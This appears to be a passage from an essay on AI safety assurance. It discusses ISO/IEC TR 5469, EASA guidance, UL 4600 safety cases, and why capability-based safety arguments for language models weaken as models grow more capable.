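Standards bodies have begun to address learned systems, mostly by extending the older approach. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI components by how far existing safety methods can handle them. It suggests, among other measures, a conventional supervisor that keeps an AI component within safe limits, which is very close to Rushby's remedy. Like the nuclear industry in the 1980s, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is starting with systems that people supervise. Its 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists a person or works alongside one, and leaves more autonomous systems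 for later.

Other standards, such as UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles, first published in 2020, require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case suits new technology because it does not depend on the program having modules, paths or readable rules. The developer has to explain why the available evidence is enough. But a persuasive argument can still be wrong, so the result depends heavily on who reviews it and what they are allowed to see.

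Developers can argue in a safety case that a language model is not yet capable enough to do serious harm. This argument weakens as models become more capable. Similarly, the advisory systems in nuclear plants were acceptable largely because they could do little damage. A developer that gives its agents more power needs other evidence of safety, such as proven limits on their actions or monitoring that outsiders have tested.

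The SAIC guidelines are a useful precedent for reviewing such a case because they specified in advance which results should lead testers to reject a system. An outside review of a language model has much less effect if nobody has agreed beforehand what the developer must do when the evidence is inadequate.
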